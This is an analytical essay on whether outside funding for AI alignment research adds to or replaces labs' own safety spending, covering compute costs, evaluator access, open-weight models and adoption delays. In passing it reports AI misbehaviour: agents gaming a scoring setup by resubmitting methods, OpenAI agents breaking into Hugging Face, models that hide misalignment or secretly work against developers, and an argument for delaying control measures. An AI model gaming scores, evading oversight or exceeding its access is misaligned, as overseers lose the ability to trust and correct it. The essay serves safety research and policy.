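The second force comes from visible accidents and near misses, which make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. That effort reduces the number of incidents, so awareness fades and effort falls again. The author compares this to a thermostat. If outside funders prevent some incidents, companies and governments will feel less pressure to act, and the extra safety work will replace work that those incidents would have prompted. Effort may still settle at a level that is far too low, for instance if AI systems only pretend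 to behave well.

Preventing small incidents could even be harmful on this view. The author divides the future into three phases:

- In the first, AI systems could not take over the world even if nobody restrained them.
- In the second, they could take over if it were not for AI control, which means measures that limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned.
- In the third, control no longer works, and safety depends on the systems being aligned.

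Warning signs are most useful before the third phase, since they could persuade governments to agree to a treaty. The author therefore wants as many of them as possible while reducing safety as little as possible, and suggests that labs hold off on control techniques that might hide problems. For funders, the author recommends policy advocacy and research on how to verify treaties, and sees less danger in ambitious alignment research that would be useful only later. The author concedes that tech companies might respond to more advocacy by spending more on lobbying, but expects this to cancel only part of the benefit.

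The commercial part of the argument assumes that labs know what another dollar of safety work would earn. They can estimate how many customers would leave over an unreliable product, but they can hardly estimate what a rare disaster would cost them. Money also may not be the main obstacle. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* says that the loss of usefulness is an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but might not account for most of its feasibility. A lab could neglect a profitable measure because nobody senior supports it, and an outside demonstration could change that.

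Saying that work "would have been done anyway" also ignores when it would have been done and who could have used it. If a lab would have produced the same result three months later, the grant still makes it available sooner. If the grantee publishes it, other labs can use it too. Under the equilibrium argument, this has a disadvantage, because every lab that uses free safety work saves money that it might spend on racing.

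The thermostat depends on people responding fairly predictably to warning signs, and there are reasons to doubt that they will. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, notes that few would have predicted that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, would cause the biggest stir in AI news in the preceding year. He adds that a spectacular success, such as an affordable Alzheimer's vaccine, could increase public enthusiasm for AI before an accident increased public worry.

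Some harms also give little warning. An article on job safety from the economics website Econlib explains that lawsuits encourage companies to prevent harm only if the companies can see the lawsuits coming, so they work better for sudden accidents than for diseases nobody expected. Asbestos companies faced liability decades after workers were first exposed, under legal rules the companies could not have anticipated. A model that hides its misalignment until it is widely used would be more like asbestos than a factory explosion, and the thermostat would respond too late.

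Safety effort also need not fall again once incidents become rarer. A law passed after an accident usually stays in force, and a lab that has hired a safety team may keep it. Preventing an incident today could then also prevent a lasting improvement in safety, which makes the author's worry more serious. But this persistence also means that outside work on other problems would not simply cause safety effort to fall back.

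Preventing incidents delays a response more when incidents are more likely to lead to one. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a small incident each year, and one incident in five leads to useful regulation. The chance of regulation is then 6% a year, or about 17% over three years. If outside work halves the number of incidents, it prevents about half an incident on average over the three years and lowers the chance of regulation to about 9%. This could be a bad trade if regulation would prevent a catastrophe, but a good one if governments would probably regulate badly or too late. No one has measured any of these probabilities for AI.

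The author acknowledges several of these problems. Responses may be delayed and uneven, and governments may do too little or too much. Without safety work, small incidents might come earlier and prompt measures that prevent the larger incidents the author hopes would lead to a treaty. It may be impossible to tell when the first phase has ended, and a lab that waited too long to introduce control measures could allow the disaster those measures were meant to prevent. Published tests that show what a model would do could raise awareness without anyone being hurt, but the author worries that even these might lead labs to fix problems before they become visible.

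### What labs would leave undone

Funders can largely avoid displacement by paying for work that labs would not do. The person who made the equilibrium argument agrees, and says it applies much less to research that is useful against catastrophe but not to a lab's business. Research on supervising AI systems far more capable than today's is a likely example, because labs can expect little profit from it. Independent checks are another, because a lab's test of its own model is a poor substitute for one by somebody with no stake in the result.

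The same choice also makes crowding in less likely, though. A lab with no interest in a subject won't cut its work on it when outside researchers get a grant to study it, but it may not follow up on their results. Outside research is most likely to raise a lab's own alignment spending when the lab cares about the problem and still has to do a lot of work to use the results.

Labs may also have too little incentive to fill the gap if outsiders leave. In a related debate about public science, David and Hall say they know of only one writer, Kealey, who argues that charity and industry could largely replace government money for basic research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats underinvestment in safety by competing firms as a familiar result, and cites work from 2016 showing that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

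In the theory of voluntary giving, a lab with a weak interest in safety cuts its own contribution by almost one unit for each unit outsiders give, but it has little to cut. Suppose the invented lab wants only 2% of all resources to go to safety. Alone, it gives 2 units, and it stops giving when outsiders reach about 2. If outsiders give 10, total safety work rises from 2 to 10, a gain of 8. The same grant produced a gain of only 2 when the lab wanted 20% for safety.

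The theory is more worrying when applied to Anthropic. Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety in the week it sampled, and outside alignment work may be worth between a quarter and four-fifths of its own alignment spending. If Anthropic behaved like the invented lab with a 6% share, each outside dollar at that scale would add only about 6 cents of alignment research, because Anthropic would move about 94 cents of its own alignment money to other aims. This is a worst case because it assumes that every outside project is a perfect substitute for one of Anthropic's. If half of the outside work were on problems Anthropic would never study, and Anthropic ignored that half when setting its own budget, the average gain would rise to about 53 cents per dollar. The kind of research a funder chooses could therefore matter more than the size of the grant.

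## Can outside researchers get the compute and model access they need?

Research that no lab would do itself can still be useless to the labs. A lab will build on an outside result only if it holds for the models the lab is building, and outside researchers often can't study those models.

AI companies own the models that everybody wants to study. An outside alignment group may have to experiment on a smaller or older model and hope that a frontier lab's newest model works the same way, while the lab's own staff can check. Researchers with NIH grants rarely have this problem. The protein they study in cancer cells is the same one a drug company hopes to block, and the company can't stop anyone else from studying it. Medical researchers do rely on stand-ins such as mice, and many findings in mice fail in people, but drug companies have to start with mice too.

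A lab may find it worthwhile to test an outside result that isn't certain to hold, as with any follow-up project. Suppose a new way of detecting deception would be worth $2 million to a lab if it worked, and a test would cost $200,000 in staff time and computing. The test is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. That chance is higher if the grantee has worked on a model close to the lab's own. The test is also alignment research that the lab would not otherwise have done, so even a result that fails the test draws in a little of the lab's money.

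### Computing, from theory to training runs

Theory needs the least computing of any kind of alignment research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, the pooled fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The announcement lists complexity theory, game theory and cryptography among the fund's subjects. A theorist in these fields needs a salary and, increasingly, an AI model to help with proofs.

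Experiments on existing models vary enormously in how much computing power they need. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, can take half an hour on one chip if the model is small. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download, has 235 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, retraining all of them takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 3.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so retraining the whole model takes almost 50 of them. Methods that adjust only a small share of the parameters need far fewer chips.

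Training a large model from scratch is in another class. The chip time it takes is roughly

hours = operations / (0.2 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 3,600)

where 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> is the most 8-bit operations an H100 can perform in a second, and 0.2 is an assumption about how much of that speed a real training run achieves. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

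The costs in the table are based on the rental price of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the price of an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. The table assumes $3 an hour because chip prices rose again in early 2026.

| Work | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Little, apart from help from AI models | Mostly salaries |
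| Fine-tuning a small model once | One chip for half an hour | $2 |
| Retraining every parameter of Qwen3-235B | About 50 H100s | $150 an hour |
| A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's | 4 million H100-hours | $12 million |
| A training run the size of GPT-5's | 46 million H100-hours | $140 million |

The last two rows cover only one successful run. A developer also pays for staff, data, failed attempts and earlier experiments. But few alignment projects need a run of that size. An exception would be testing whether a large model is safer when certain material is left out of its training data.

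Ordinary grants pay for a fair amount of the cheaper work. The Alignment Project typically gives between £50,000 and £1 million per project, and may add computing and expert support. Half of a £1 million grant would cover the rental of 50 H100s for about six months. Half of a £50,000 grant would cover one H100 for a little over a year, enough for thousands of half-hour experiments.

Larger nonprofits have more money, but they also have more expenses to cover. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI expected to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. The money also has to pay for a governance team, more than 20 fellows a year and a series of workshops. If FAR.AI spent a third of the $30 million on chips, it could rent about 380 H100s for a year.

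Some governments provide computing directly. The US National AI Research Resource, launched as a pilot in 2024, offers researchers time on public machines and on computing donated by companies. Alignment groups compete for it with researchers from every other field that uses AI. Free computing also helps only with models that researchers can run themselves, and no public scheme can supply the weights of a closed model.

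### What $160 million buys

Coefficient Giving's grant of up to $160 million to Resolution, an alignment organisation formerly called Sequent, is an unusually large attempt to close the gap. Resolution says the money should put rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with the frontier labs. Resolution is guaranteed $108 million, some of which it will pass on to other researchers. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs.

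Resolution plans to buy tokens, the small pieces of text that labs charge for when people use their models, so that AI can help with its theoretical work. It will also pay for chips for small and medium-sized experiments. It has ruled out large training runs, probably because they would be too expensive or unnecessary. Going by the table, one run the size of GPT-5's would use up most of the grant. Resolution could afford a run the size of Kimi K2.5's, but it can download Kimi K2.5 for free.

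If Resolution spent all $160 million renting H100s, it could get about 6,100 of them for a year. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.74 million H100s and Anthropic had more than a million. Resolution would have about 0.35% as much computing power as OpenAI.

That comparison has the same flaw as comparing grants with a lab's whole budget, because OpenAI uses most of its chips to serve customers and build more powerful models. The rough estimate from Anthropic's accounts is that it spends between $180 million and $710 million a year on computing for alignment. If Resolution spent $52 million on computing in a year, that would be between 7% and 29% of Anthropic's spending. Its researchers would have less computing power than Anthropic's alignment team, but they could run many of the same kinds of experiment.

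OpenAI similarly says that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing, but that labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry. OpenAI has an interest in describing the field this way, since it implies that the work closest to its products belongs inside the company. But its claim about computing is consistent with the costs above. Money can buy most of the computing an alignment group needs, short of training a frontier model, but it helps much less with getting access to models that labs don't share.

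### What each kind of access allows

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model lies when a user pressures it. The researcher can send prompts to count the lies and find out which kinds of pressure produce them. If allowed to fine-tune the model, the researcher can also test whether training it on honest answers removes the habit or only hides it. Access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer, lets the researcher look for signs that the model represents the truth internally while writing something false. The researcher can find out when the lying began by using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

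| Access | What it lets a researcher do | Research it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Send text and read the answers | Tests of behaviour, including attempts to provoke failures |
| Fine-tuning through the lab | Train the model further without seeing its weights | Tests of whether training creates or removes a fault |
| Activations | Read, and sometimes change, the model's internal computations | Interpretability and lie detectors |
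| Weights | Run, retrain and take apart a private copy | All of the above, without asking the lab |
| Unreleased models and training records | Study checkpoints, training data and internal use | Research on how faults arise, and checks before release |

Anyone can pay to prompt a released model, so a grant can fund extensive behavioural testing of the models labs sell. The results are likely to hold for the lab, because the researcher and the lab are studying the same model. Researchers learn less from these tests about what causes the behaviour, and the tests may also become less reliable as models improve. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned in May that without deeper access, outside evaluators and governments may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about the risk of losing control of AI.

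Some outside evaluators already get more access than customers do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models.

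Outside researchers have usually had only a short time with a model before its release. Among the cases in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had two weeks with one of OpenAI's coding models, the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and the UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch. A week is enough to run existing tests, but hardly enough to find an unexpected behaviour, work out its cause and develop a remedy, which is the kind of result a lab would be most likely to build on.

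### Outsiders inside the labs

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Accenture was already a business partner, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding.

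CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only group at the top of a three-level system. Middle-level groups receive less information but can also publish freely. Bottom-level groups, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

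OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is more restricted. Depending on their task, the four chosen groups may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk with OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo Research will examine whether training could have taught models to secretly work against their developers. Transluce will check OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models while they train.

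Critics say this falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's six-person team gets four months and Transluce gets six weeks.

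Whether this access crowds in private R&D depends as much on its purpose as on its depth. Most of these groups are there to check whether a lab's models and safeguards are safe, rather than to develop new alignment methods. Their checks can still lead to research at the lab, which has to find the cause of any unexpected fault it learns about. Goodfire's project comes closest to the mechanism in the medical studies, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who are supposed to use them to make their models safer.

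The arrangements also draw resources out of the labs. OpenAI has promised Apollo and Transluce the compute they need for their tests. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have provided access and tokens. A philanthropist who pays an embedded researcher's salary may therefore also secure the use of the lab's chips and some of its employees' time. But the labs seem to have given outsiders access because of public incidents and political pressure, and there is no sign that grants led them to do so. If a funder offered to pay for 60 more METR employees, Anthropic could still admit only six.

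Because of confidentiality, Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so other labs can't build on those results. An embedded researcher may therefore produce findings that are very useful to one lab but that no other lab sees, whereas NIH grant holders publish theirs.

Outside researchers can also get model access through fellowships. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study, came from a team that included a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, a researcher at Berkeley, and Anthropic staff. The team experimented on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, access they could not have bought with a grant.

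### Are open-weight models good enough?

Everyone else can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, study and modify. Researchers get every kind of access in the table except the last, and some developers also publish parts of their training records. No company has to approve the experiment or the paper, and other researchers can repeat the work on the same model.

The best open-weight models are close behind the leading closed ones. Since January 2026, they have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, released in the same week as Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. These scores are uncertain, and their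 error ranges overlap.

A four-month lag can make the gap between open and closed models sound smaller than it is, because closed models may have improved a great deal since they were at the open model's level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 reached that score, the best closed model scored 60.

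The lag between open and closed models also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the overall gap has widened slightly since October 2025. These lags are measured from a closed model's release, but the lab's staff use the model before then. If they had it for two months before release, an outsider who works only on open models is six months behind them rather than four.

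A six-month lag between closed and open models would hardly matter for much alignment research. An open model as capable as last winter's best closed model can flatter users, invent facts and exploit loopholes in its instructions, so researchers can study these faults in it. The lag matters most for faults that first appear in more capable models. The labs see those first, and outside researchers can't study their causes until an open model develops them too.

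Some kinds of finding are also more likely than others to carry over from open models to closed ones. The discovery that a particular open model has learned to cheat on tests is only weak evidence about Claude or GPT. A technique for detecting cheating is more likely to carry over, because closed models probably have similar basic designs and learn from similar text. However, each lab handles the later stages of training differently, and those stages shape much of the behaviour that alignment researchers care about.

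There is little direct evidence on whether outside researchers can get the compute and model access they need. The closest comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents looked for training methods to correct ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The improvements largely remained when the best methods were applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

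This is encouraging, but even the model that is 4.7 times as large as a very small one is still small. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus has 397 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as the smallest models in the study. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks, which labs use heavily. The effects of a method that works on a finished open model could wear off if a lab kept training the model.

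In their experiment on Claude, which used a different set-up, an AI agent searched for training data that would correct all ten faults in the unfinished Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of those faults, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. This shows that the same style of search can work on a frontier model, but not that a method found on an open model will work on one, because the agent worked directly on the frontier model and started afresh.

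A lab could find out whether a particular technique carries over by trying it. Publishing its failures as well as its successes would make the results more useful to funders, since a record of which findings carried over would help grantees choose open models and problems that give results a lab can use.

### Paying AI systems to do the research

Chen and colleagues also provide evidence that funders can now pay for alignment research without hiring more alignment researchers. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. They could read and build on one another's results.

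The score for each test measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the original model behaved well 60% of the time and the retrained one 80%, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests. The mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so it was hard to succeed by doing well on only one. The experimenters rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also kept one test hidden from the agents, and the leading method improved on the original model on that test for all ten faults.

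For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The setup favored the agents, because each person had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts, some of which would have been lucky.

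Even so, a funder could run an automated search for roughly the price of one person's proposal. Chen and colleagues put an agent at about $4 an hour. They paid people $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for an eight-hour proposal. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and half an hour of chip time for each of 150 methods would add about $300. The literature survey, monitoring and scoring would cost extra.

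The wage problem in David and Hall's model, where grantees use outside money to hire researchers away from firms, is weaker when grantees buy tokens, because that takes nobody from a lab's alignment team. The lab that sells the tokens receives the money, and the grantee competes with the lab's other customers for scarce chips, but a few thousand dollars is too little to affect the lab's finances or other customers' access to chips.

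A grantee can also rent a closed model to do the research, so the open-weight lag applies only to the model under study. Labs can still use their newest models before anyone else, but that advantage may be small for this kind of work. The agent in the Claude experiment was Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly lower on Epoch AI's index than the model it was correcting. An outside group with a released model could probably have done the same search if Anthropic had given it the checkpoint.

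Automated research works best where success is easy to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended problems where people can't readily tell a good answer from a bad one. Much of what labs have little commercial reason to study is of this kind. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The monitors caught these attempts, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

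If a lab can find its own remedy for sycophancy in two days for a couple of thousand dollars, a published remedy saves it very little. At that price, $1 million would pay for hundreds of searches, but there are fewer well-understood faults than that. Good tests are in shorter supply, and the agents in this study depended on people to choose or build them.

An alignment group could therefore do more for labs by building a reliable test for an unmeasured fault than by correcting a fault that everyone has already measured. It could develop the test on open-weight models and publish it, and a lab could then use its own agents to do the research on its unreleased models. The lab would have to pay for that research, but it would not have to give anyone outside access to its models.

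## Is AI moving too fast for the effect to appear?

Public research money often takes more than a decade to show up in a company's inventions. Azoulay and colleagues found that only about 20% of NIH grants made between 1980 and 1985 had produced research relevant to a patent within ten years. For grants from 1991 to 1995, the share was on track to reach almost 40%. This may be because the NIH became better at steering science towards treatments, or because companies started to patent discoveries at an earlier stage, in which case the treatments would not have arrived any sooner.

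The delay varies by disease. About 15 years after funding, patents had cited work from over 60% of the grants for allergies and infectious diseases, but from only 20% of those for mental health. Approved drugs take longer. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

If alignment grants took that long, labs would have replaced their models many times over before any effect appeared.

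### What takes the time

Public money for energy research can take years to produce even scientific papers. *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending* (Popp, 2015) compared the energy research budgets of OECD countries with the papers their researchers published between 1991 and 2011. Extra money was still producing extra papers after ten years in biofuels and energy efficiency, seven in wind and six in solar. These are the longest delays. Most of the extra wind papers, for example, appeared within three years. Popp suggests that the late biofuels papers may come from people and laboratories that the early money brought into the field.

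Popp then looked for citations to the papers in US patents. In the more recent part of his data, the chance that a patent would cite a paper resulting from new funding was highest 10 to 12 years after the funding. But the patent office took about five years to process an application. Allowing for that, inventors began to apply for these patents about a year after the funding and continued for up to 13 years.

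Before anyone can apply for a patent, scientists have to run experiments and publish their papers, sometimes after trying several journals. A drug company then has to find a molecule that works and test it in people. Popp puts the average time from the first human tests to an application for approval at nine years, and cites a 2012 study by Toole that estimated 17 to 24 years from public research money to such an application. An energy company may have to build a pilot plant and then a full-sized one before it knows whether a process is profitable.

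AI products can face similar delays in regulated industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems that match doctors' accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. Coding assistants, which need no such approval, spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. An alignment method that a lab uses to train its models is more like a coding assistant, since nobody outside the lab has to approve it.

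### From an outside result to a lab's model

*The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) examines 1,747 AI papers from 2015 to 2022 on subjects such as fairness, privacy and explaining AI decisions. The papers that reached public code repositories took about a year to do so, and those that reached patents took up to eight years. AI research can therefore look almost as slow as medical research when measured by patents, and some of the apparent gap between the two fields may come from the choice of measure.

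But only a small share of the papers reached either a patent or a repository. Some of the repositories may also belong to the papers' authors, and code in a repository doesn't show that a lab has trained a model with it. We have to look at individual cases to see whether a lab has.

The best-known case is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in May 2023. Developers who train a model from human feedback usually train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the main model produce answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to skip both steps by training the main model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO performed about as well as the older methods or better, with hardly any tuning.

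The French company Mistral used DPO to train a version of its Mixtral model. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), this version was the best open-weight model in December 2023, about seven months after the DPO paper. Meta also used DPO, as it reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* in July 2024, 14 months after the DPO paper. Meta still trained a reward model to select good answers for an earlier stage of training, kept collecting new human ratings, and took steps to make DPO more stable. So Meta continued its own work on human feedback even with a free outside method available, though we can't tell whether it spent more or less on that work.

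More recently, Cam, Puria and colleagues reported in *Alignment Pretraining* (21 December 2025) that language models trained on text about misaligned AIs became less aligned. Training on artificial text about good AIs had the opposite effect, and the researchers urged labs to adopt this method.

By March 2026, OpenAI had tested it in an experiment described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. The researchers made three versions of a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 of the group's documents about AIs choosing to behave well, another on 230,000 about AIs choosing to behave badly, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason but left out safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

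On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. In ordinary conversations, the version with good examples behaved about as well as the version with bad examples, and both did at least as well as the version with neither. When the models acted as agents, OpenAI found no significant difference on average. It tried only one set of documents at one stage of training, so another variant might work better.

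OpenAI only tested the work and did not adopt it, but the test shows how quickly a lab can respond. OpenAI could start from a dataset the outside group had already published. OpenAI also published its disappointing results, with suggestions for further research, so the group could respond.

Anthropic has used a similar idea in its own training. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that fictional stories about admirable AIs made Claude better aligned, even in tests that looked nothing like the stories. It was published in May 2026, five months after the outside paper, but Anthropic may have had the idea independently.

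We can't estimate the average delay from a few chosen successes. People remember results that developers used, such as DPO, and forget the rest. Suppose labs adopt only 3 of 100 outside results, after 7, 10 and 14 months. The average delay for those three is about ten months, but labs never adopt the typical result. Recent cases also look fast because there hasn't been time to observe long delays. By November 2026, the longest delay anyone could have observed for a result from December 2025 was 11 months.

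The NIH study avoids this problem because it starts with the grants and includes those that led to nothing. An alignment funder could do the same by taking every grant from one year and asking the labs which of the results they had tried, and when.

### Three clocks

Claims about the speed of AI often mix up how soon a lab can use a result, how soon it changes its budget, and how soon the result goes out of date. The cases above concern only the first, and none of them shows crowding in. OpenAI's test, for example, used staff time and computing power, but OpenAI may have taken both from another alignment project.

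Budgets can respond much more slowly than researchers do. Drug companies in the British study adjusted their research spending so gradually that closing half of a gap would take them more than six years. AI labs can probably move faster. Anthropic, for example, bought extra computing capacity at short notice, though hiring specialised researchers takes longer.

Meanwhile, the outside result may lose its value. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, October 2025) proposed a simple way to stop a model from learning bad habits along with useful skills. Earlier research had found that a model trained to write insecure code can become malicious in general. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, then removed it when they tested the model. The model still learned to write insecure code but was much less malicious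 elsewhere. They argue that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less.

Six months later, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reported that the method can hide the problem instead of removing it. Eight copies of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the same instruction still misbehaved under various other instructions, including a harmless one. Tan and colleagues had already noticed part of this problem in their own models, where an instruction such as "You write insecure code" could bring back the malicious behaviour.

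Other results go out of date because somebody improves on them. *Activation Oracles* (December 2025) describes language models that answer plain-language questions about another model's internal computations. By the following June, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) had listed several faults in these models, including vague and invented answers, and proposed better training data and a stronger way to feed in the computations. A lab that waited until then would have had little reason to use the original method, but the original work was still useful because the improved version builds on it.

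The cost of waiting is easy to calculate if a result loses value at a steady rate. If *h* is the time it takes to lose half its value, the share left after a delay of *t* is

share left = (1/2)<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

With a half-life of one year, 71% of the value remains after six months and 25% after two years. The half-lives in the table are assumptions, since none of these cases includes a measured one.

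| Half-life of the result | Left after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 3 years | 89% | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| 10 years | 97% | 93% | 87% | 76% |

How much value a finding keeps depends on the ratio of the delay to its half-life. A medical finding with a half-life of twenty years also keeps 71% of its value after a ten-year delay. AI can therefore move much faster than medicine without losing the benefit of outside research, as long as labs respond faster by the same factor.

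Hiring delays could keep a lab from following up on a new result. Suppose the result would be worth $1 million to the lab if used immediately, its value halves every year, and the follow-up research costs $400,000. If the lab already has suitable staff and needs six months, the result will still be worth about $710,000, so the lab goes ahead. If it has to recruit a team and needs two years, the result will be worth only $250,000, so the lab doesn't do the research. If the value halved every three years instead, the result would still be worth about $630,000 after two years, and the lab would hire.

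This treats each result separately, though. A team hired too late to respond to one result may be able to respond to the next without a hiring delay. A lab that expects a steady flow of useful outside work also has a reason to recruit before any particular result appears. Several years of dependable grants might therefore increase a lab's research more than the same money spent all at once.

### Does speed help or hurt crowding in?

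Speed helps because labs and outsiders can build on each other's work repeatedly in the time it takes to develop one drug. Human testing of a typical drug takes nine years, which is long enough for 36 exchanges if each takes three months, as it did between the *Alignment Pretraining* paper and OpenAI's test. If even a few exchanges led a lab to take on new research, crowding in could appear within a year or two.

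But much of the delay in medicine consists of private research. A drug company pays for years of trials, and economists count that spending when they test whether public money draws in private money. A lab that can adopt a published method in two weeks benefits sooner, but it may add only two weeks of its own work. Fast adoption is good for safety if the method works, but it is weak evidence that outside funding has led the lab to spend much of its own money.

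Training researchers has stronger evidence behind it than any other channel, but it is also among the slowest. A doctoral student who starts today will need several years to finish. Resolution believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive in the next few years. If so, many students would graduate too late to affect how labs build it. Shorter fellowships and career grants for experienced researchers would be less affected. If progress is slower, trained researchers should stay useful longer than most papers, because they can learn new methods.

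Short delays would also make crowding in harder to detect. Popp criticises energy studies that compare public spending with patents from the same year or the next. Public energy research rarely affects patents that quickly, so he thinks those studies mostly pick up energy prices and other factors that affect both public and private research. In AI, a real effect might well appear within a year, but so would the effect of a shared cause. After an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face, funders and labs might both spend more on alignment, and an observer could easily mistake the labs' reaction to the incident for a reaction to the grants.

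### Faster grants

Funders can start research sooner, although they cannot stop its results from becoming outdated. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and dropped some steps from its approval process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its much larger grant to Resolution took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

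Suppose a funder cuts its decision time from six months to six weeks. If the planned research would lose half its value with each year of delay, this administrative change makes the research worth about 30% more, provided that the grantee can start at once.

Many grantees can't expand quickly. Coefficient points out that organisations need time to grow, hire and plan, so it values money that arrives today more than money that arrives in two years. Part of Resolution's grant depends on how well it hires. Coefficient also says that a shortage of its own staff time is the main limit on its impact.

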